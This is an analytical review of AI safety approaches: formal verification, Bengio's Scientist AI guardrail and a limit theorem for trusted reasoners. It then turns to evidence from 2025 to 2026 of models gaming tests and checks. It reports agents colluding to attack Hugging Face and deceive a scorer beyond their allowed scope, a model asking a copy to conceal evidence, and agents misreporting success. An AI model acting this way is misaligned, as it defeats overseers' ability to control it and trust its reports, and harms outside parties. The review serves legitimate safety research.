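In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a learned guardrail. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could help researchers and judge whether another system's proposed action was too dangerous.

The plan depends on considering several theories at once. Suppose the Scientist AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to the theory that the patient's kidneys are healthy and 10 per cent to the theory that they are failing. If a dose has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm under the first theory and a 40 per cent chance under the second, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 4.1 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the dose, even though the risk under the more likely theory is below that limit.

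This approach could cover situations for which nobody can write a model by hand, but it produces only an estimate. In practice a network has to approximate the probabilities, though more computation should bring them closer to what the data justify. If the network assigns the kidney theory a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the data justify 1 in 10, the guardrail allows the dose. Tegmark and Omohundro would want a proof before letting the pump act, while Bengio would accept a cautious probability from a system with no reason to deceive anyone. Nobody yet knows whether training can produce a highly capable system without goals, and the guardrail's safety depends on the answer.

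### What ARIA and DARPA changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the largest public attempt to build such a system, a programme called *Safeguarded AI*, directed by Dalrymple, with a budget of £59 million. One part of the programme was to produce a language and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another was to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose workflow in which a frontier model would help build the world models and proofs, and a gatekeeper would check its output.

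ARIA cancelled the original version of the second part. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected no team for it, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the abilities it was meant to develop. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. The thesis also gives a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead.

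In May 2026 ARIA narrowed the first applications to cybersecurity and invited proposals for the most ambitious security-critical systems that current methods could verify. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Faster AI progress is a good reason to stop funding better provers. But the change in focus also moved the programme towards software, where specifications are easiest to write, and away from the general workflow that would have tested the larger claim.

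DARPA, the American defence research agency, started the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme in 2022. It funds hybrids of learned and symbolic components for which engineers can provide evidence of safety, and tests them on missions such as surveying a city with uncrewed aircraft. DARPA has published little about how complete systems performed, so the programme is hard to judge from outside.

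### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson set out the fullest criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He began with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to guarantee that certain bugs would not make the software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing as a whole, or even failures caused by a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If the risks add up, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

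Dickson doubts that anyone can model the threats people fear most. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need a starting state, and a map of just a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about DNA in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

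Harm is hard to define even with a perfect model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong date, so a chatbot's developer can't specify "no misinformation" by requiring that every statement be true. The developer also doesn't know who will read an answer or where they will repost it.

A programmer extended this objection to software in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof can establish that a program does what its author wants, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The prover would need to know about every program that might receive the requests. I think this is the most damaging example because it doesn't depend on the messiness of biology.

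Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and that the machine has no hidden wiring or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. AI may make proofs easier to produce, but Dickson sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and specifications. If only a superintelligent system could supply them, they wouldn't be available until after the danger had arrived.

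### How much a rough model can do

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the proponents' main reply, argues that a model can be rough and still be sound. The pump's model, for example, gives a range that contains the true amount of drug the patient will have at noon, and the proof needs only the upper end. A model that covers every real possibility, along with some impossible ones, is called a sound overapproximation.

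The reply applies the idea to viruses. Forecasting an illness precisely might require simulating a body, but checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells may be enough to show that the virus can't infect them. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that would be 90,000 pairs. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a substantive answer to Dickson's point about the 36 trillion cells, but it has two gaps. Some viruses, including herpes viruses, enter cells by using several proteins together, so testing pairs could miss them. A virus could also do harm without entering any human cell, for example by destroying wheat. The first gap is in the model and the second is in the specification, and a proof would not reveal either.

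The reply also makes large concessions. Its author doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. Agustín Martinez Suñe added that the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but less so of Tegmark and Omohundro, who promised a guaranteed solution.

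Verifying only that a backup controller can still take over requires less modelling. An advanced controller might run an electricity grid while a program checks that, for the next two steps, a simple and cautious controller could still return the grid to safety. If not, the cautious controller takes over at once. The proof then has to cover only a short period, but somebody must have shown beforehand which states the backup can recover from.

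A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and thought monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But monitoring tests the assumptions behind the guarantee. With a drug pump, for example, a blood test checks whether the patient clears the drug as fast as the pump's safety proof assumes. The objection to sound approximations is much stronger when the system deals with people. Another critic in the same discussion asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, given that the proposal is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit it. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be sound, but almost no message to a person would pass the check.

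To address hidden wiring, the proponents suggest cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. Distant users could then check a claim, but they would still have to trust whoever inspected the hardware. Relatedly, Marra and colleagues say researchers still need to establish when guarantees for separate components extend to a complete system.

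Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. They can do this for a lock, a gatekeeper or an operating system, but they don't design patients or voters, so a guarantee about those people will depend on measurements and assumptions for the foreseeable future.

### A limit on systems that never make false claims

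Some limits apply even inside a computer, where the description can be complete. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved one for AI systems that may answer "don't know". The paper is part of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
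- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. It holds for planning and for program verification, which here means deciding whether a program always stops.

For program verification, the proof adapts the methods of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that takes as input another program *P* and a record *T* of the AI system *A* at work. *G* first checks whether *T* is a genuine record of *A* concluding that *P* always stops. If it isn't, *G* stops. If it is, *G* runs *P* on the input (*P*, *T*) and outputs something different from *P*'s output.

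If *A* is accurate, *G* always stops, because it runs *P* only when *A* has correctly concluded that *P* stops. But *A* can never conclude that *G* always stops. If it did, and left the record *T*, then *G* given the input (*G*, *T*) would run itself on that same input and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. *A* can't conclude that *G* fails to stop either, since that would be false, so it has to abstain. People who trust *A* can still use this argument to conclude that *G* always stops.

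The result also applies to planning, because a planner can treat each stage of a program's run as a state of the world and stopping as the goal. For any deterministic system that is accurate and trusted, there is a planning problem on which it must answer "don't know", even though a short proof shows that no plan reaches the goal. A similar theorem applies to whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, provided that *A* always stops and never enters such a state itself.

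The human proof depends on the assumption that *A* is accurate. If *A* were inaccurate, it might approve a program that runs for ever, and *G* would then run for ever too. A second AI system given the same assumption could produce the same proof, so the theorem doesn't show that people have an ability machines lack. Retraining *A* to recognise *G* wouldn't remove the limit, because the new version would have its own *G*.

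The theorem concerns the worst case, and *G* was constructed only to produce one. An accurate, trusted system might still solve nearly every problem that people care about. The result also does little to undermine Guaranteed Safe AI, because a gatekeeper is allowed to reject an action when it has no proof. But the theorem does imply that an accurate, completely trusted system must abstain on some problems that its users can solve.

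### Formal and informal proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that machines would take over proving has held up well. They noted that one program could prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and that another could prove 82.6 per cent in 2022. The proponents' reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formally stated competition problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year.

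A proof that an AI system writes in ordinary mathematical prose takes far more work to check than one that Lean has accepted. When Lean has accepted a proof, as with AlphaProof, a mathematician can concentrate on the formal statement. Somebody has to follow every step of an informal proof, because one false step can invalidate a long argument that otherwise looks convincing. Even if only one informal proof in a hundred is wrong, mathematicians have to check them all, because nobody knows in advance which one it is.

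This gap is easiest to close in mathematics, because its statements are exact and its proofs don't depend on measurements. Lean could check every line of the argument about the pump, but a doctor would still need blood tests to find out how quickly the patient clears the drug.

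## Unwanted solutions from systems with both abilities (2025 to 2026)

A proof needs a specification, and nobody has written one for most of the work that companies now give to language models. Developers therefore train and judge the models largely by tests, which can leave out requirements just as the delivery robot's goal left out care. But these models have much of the common sense that STRIPS and MYCIN lacked, and can predict that tipping the table will break the vase and that the owner will mind. If unwanted solutions came only from a lack of common sense, as Case's first claim suggests, these models should produce few of them.

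One test, drawn from the dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky, is whether a system takes shortcuts that it knows people would reject.

### Cheating against instructions

In June 2025 METR reported that recent frontier models were cheating on its tasks, some of which came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one example, in which a model altered the clock that the scoring program relied on. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking or specification gaming.

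METR then tried adding instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reports the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

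These round percentages could come from as few as 20 runs each, which would make the gap between 80 and 95 per cent only three runs. The differences between the rows therefore mean little, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR also asked OpenAI's o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered that it did not. This fits Bensinger's phrase about a genie that knows but doesn't care.

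A smaller study, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, adapted scenarios from METR and another research group. It also found that o3 cheated far more than any of the other four models tested, often after being told not to.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

METR had to detect each case of cheating, and could have missed some. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by writing tests that a correct program must fail. For example, the task might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while the test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the written description if it conflicted with the tests. A model whose program passes must therefore have cheated, perhaps by treating 7 as a special case, and an honest model scores zero.

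These tasks came in two versions. The one-off version changed the expected answer in a single test. The conflicting version kept the original test and added another that requires a different answer to the same question.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of those based on short programming exercises. GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent.

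The conflicting tasks are better evidence than tasks with a single odd test, which a model might take as a sign of what the developer really wants, despite the instructions. If one test requires the answer 4 and another requires 5 for the same input, no reading of the description satisfies both. To pass, the model has to change the tests or write a program that gives different answers for the same input. Some models did the second by having the program count how often it had run.

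On the short exercises, cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, and GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the conflicting exercises. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, which reduced GPT-5's rate to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent. Both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt neither asked them to pass all the tests nor advised them about faulty ones. Strict instructions had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent under a looser prompt.

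Letting a model end the attempt by handing the problem to a person helped more with these larger tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models thus depended on a set-up that kept sending them back to a task with no honest solution. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

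### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil METR's (2026) attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is a measure of ability, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

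Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if the researchers discard the three cheating attempts. The rate is below 50 per cent by the first method and above it by the other two, so the choice of method also changes the model's estimated time horizon.

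| Treatment of cheating | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

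A model may need considerable skill to cheat successfully on a ten-hour task, but its success doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Developers who choose safeguards by measuring what a model can do therefore have less evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

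Most of the agents that started the exchange had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible in this way. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the work, but expected the scoring program to examine the record of their actions and reject those answers. They looked for information about the scorer in order to deceive it.

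METR concluded that this, rather than theft of the answers, was the main motive for the attack. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave a reason connected with the scorer in their written reasoning. It was the main reason for about 60 per cent, while about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The attack was unnecessary. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

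The agents had been instructed to use only the specified weakness. METR found none that had mistaken the attack for part of the task, and many wrote that it was not. One described attacking outside systems as "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In rare cases, ethical objections had some effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. None of the agents whose records METR examined tried to alert a person.

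The findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully and could not run the research model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

### A misread goal, an unadopted goal or a learned habit

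A model might cheat because it misread the goal, because it understood the goal but did not adopt it, or because training rewarded it for passing tests. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If the user states the wish clearly | If a researcher asks about the shortcut | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | Cheating stops | The model says the user would accept it | No particular trend |
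| Goal understood but not adopted | Cheating continues | The model says the user would object | No particular trend |
| Training rewarded passing tests | Cheating continues wherever a scorer might reward it | Either answer | Cheating grows if it earns reward |

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a version of the first explanation. The prompt conveys only part of what the user intends, and the agent pursues the prompt. The agent can then exploit whatever the user assumed or ruled out without saying so. GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 per cent on the short exercises fits this account well, because the strict prompt supplied a missing instruction and the model nearly always followed it.

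Some of what agents write about their work also fits this pattern. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had used one. In 291 runs (43 per cent), the agent described the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (17 per cent), it questioned whether the method was valid but still submitted the result. Most of the rest discussed only whether the result would hold up on new data. Another language model classified the runs, and agents may have had doubts that they did not write down.

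Misreading can't explain why models ignored a plain request not to cheat, or why agents attacked a company after writing that the attack was outside their task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two more reasons to think that models cheat deliberately. In games, models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and dismissed legitimate moves before cheating, and a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again. The first reason is stronger because repetition rules out an accidental slip but not a misunderstanding of the rules.

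Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained copies of o3 to hold different assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so at later stages of its original training. This experiment separates the explanations better than most because it sets what the user wants directly against what earns reward.

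*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in the environment it studied, visible cheating appeared only in models that could already predict what the evaluator would accept. This is unsurprising, because a model can hardly deceive an evaluator it can't predict, but it suggests that understanding alone doesn't remove the danger.

The second and third explanations are compatible, since training on tests may be how a model comes to understand a goal without adopting it. Together they fit the evidence better than misreading alone, though misreading still seems to account for much of the cheating under loose instructions. Loosemore expected a system with common sense to take only shortcuts it believed people would accept, and o3 is a counterexample. His suggestion that a machine should check with people before carrying out a doubtful plan looks much better,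 given what happened when models could hand over a task.

But a habit of seeking high scores doesn't explain everything the Hugging Face agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and wrote that this would help their peers. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had had some training in collaboration, which might be the cause, but METR could not investigate this.

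Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the deception and sabotage. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for a permitted shortcut is still learning to follow instructions, whereas one rewarded for a forbidden shortcut learns that instructions don't matter.

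### How common it is, and whether it is falling

Most of these figures come from tasks that researchers designed to tempt a model or that had no honest solution, so they don't show how often models cheat in normal work. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July attack was therefore not unique, but calculating how often such incidents happen would also require the number of ordinary sessions.

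Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common, and that Transluce rated nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts severe. If that figure held generally, a programmer who ran 200 sessions a month would have about four severe cases among them.

The trend in cheating is unclear. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, were 65 per cent less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. Zhong and colleagues also found less cheating in the newer Claude models. But in early 2026 METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one early set of tasks. Rogero cites three comparisons across developers. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more,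 though each had one company's models as an exception. In the third, more capable models cheated less.

Even a clear fall in observed faults would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults were easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to escape detection, particularly since OpenAI had recorded Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* supports this concern. In its experiments, training in following instructions appeared to make models better at predicting the evaluator, while their safety behaviour partly held back the cheating, so a model could cheat less and still be able to cheat.

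### Wiser machines or more explicit ones

If common sense doesn't prevent unwanted solutions, developers might aim for something closer to wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Bengio and Mitchell, argue for this in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024).

The paper describes wisdom as a way of handling problems that analysis can't solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People use rules of thumb for such problems, such as "avoid the worst case", but the rules often conflict. A wise person also has metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct their own thinking. In one example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient better. Her wisdom lies in choosing between two sensible rules, "trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more".

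Johnson and colleagues think machines with this ability would be safer. A system that knew the limits of its knowledge could anticipate its failures and recognise risky moments. It could also fill in what people leave unsaid when they set a goal, which is itself a problem too open-ended for analysis. They would rather give AI systems good strategies than a fixed list of correct values, because people disagree about values and change them over time. One such strategy is to hold back when an action might be harmful by any of several conflicting human standards.

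The option to hand over a task is a small test of this idea, and the two OpenAI models did well on it. The Hugging Face agents are a warning, because they used something resembling metacognition mostly to cheat. They correctly recognised that their tasks were impossible, consulted one another and sometimes respected a veto. Johnson and colleagues observe that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might too. But people develop both while growing up among other people, so the link may not hold for a system that learned to monitor its thinking because this raised its score.

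There is also a case for the opposite priority, which is to build a careful system that reasons in explicit steps, even if its judgement is less impressive. Suppose an AI adviser tells a company to close a factory. If it has good judgement but gives no reasons, a manager who disagrees can only defer to it or ignore it. If it shows that the advice rests on a forecast of falling demand, the manager can point out that a new customer has just signed a contract. Wisdom is also hard to distinguish from advice that merely sounds wise. Johnson and colleagues concede that wisdom is difficult to test and that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons, which is also how training on tests goes wrong.

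Written steps can help people catch misconduct, especially when a model needs those steps to reach its answer, as METR's experiments with hints showed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned about the agents' motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had avoided training the models based on how that reasoning looked. Rogero cites earlier experiments in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to hide it and kept cheating.

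But explicit reasoning did not stop the attack. The agents planned it step by step in writing, and people discovered why only afterwards. The agents also wrote far more than the investigators could read, just as Deep Blue examined more positions than anyone could read. A careful reasoner with poor judgement can also repeat MYCIN's mistake of prescribing a correct drug to a patient who will die of something else.

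Explicit reasoning still seems the safer priority where mistakes are hard to reverse, provided that developers don't train models to disguise it. If a system that reasons explicitly goes wrong, people have a better chance of finding out how. The two aims also overlap, since Johnson and colleagues suggest that systems should describe their own strategies. For present systems, letting a model hand a faulty task to a person, as Zhong and colleagues recommend, is simpler and may be more useful than either aim.

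### Whether uniting the abilities raised the stakes

Both the boat that circled in a lagoon and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a score instead of what their designers wanted. The boat could only crash into other boats in a game, but the agents understood software and language well enough to find one another, divide up the work and harm a company that had no part in the test. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, says that the author first thought early reports of agents "leaving notes" might be a misunderstanding, then found several active systems for exchanging messages.

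Some of this resembles what Omohundro predicted. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared computing infrastructure or login credentials, which would help with many goals besides the task at hand. His prediction about survival fits less well, because some agents ended their own runs for the sake of the group. This doesn't refute his argument, since an agent that cares about a collective project can give up its own run to advance it. But it counts against a simple picture of each agent protecting itself.

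The danger came from the test conditions as well as the models' ability. OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking for the test, run a huge number of agents at once and given some of them enough resources to work for days. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks. The same models might have done no harm with fewer resources or an easy way to report a broken task. Nobody has published a comparison with weaker models under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the danger came from better reasoning and how much from the set-up.

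METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, also supports Case's fourth claim. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people knowing. In its evaluation of Sol, METR wrote that a lack of capability currently limits the risk of a catastrophic loss of control more than good alignment does. If so, the risk will grow as the models become more capable, unless their conduct or the safeguards around them also improve.

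The same abilities helped people understand the attack. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and said they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had without AI. They also had to allow for the possibility that its analysis was misleading them.
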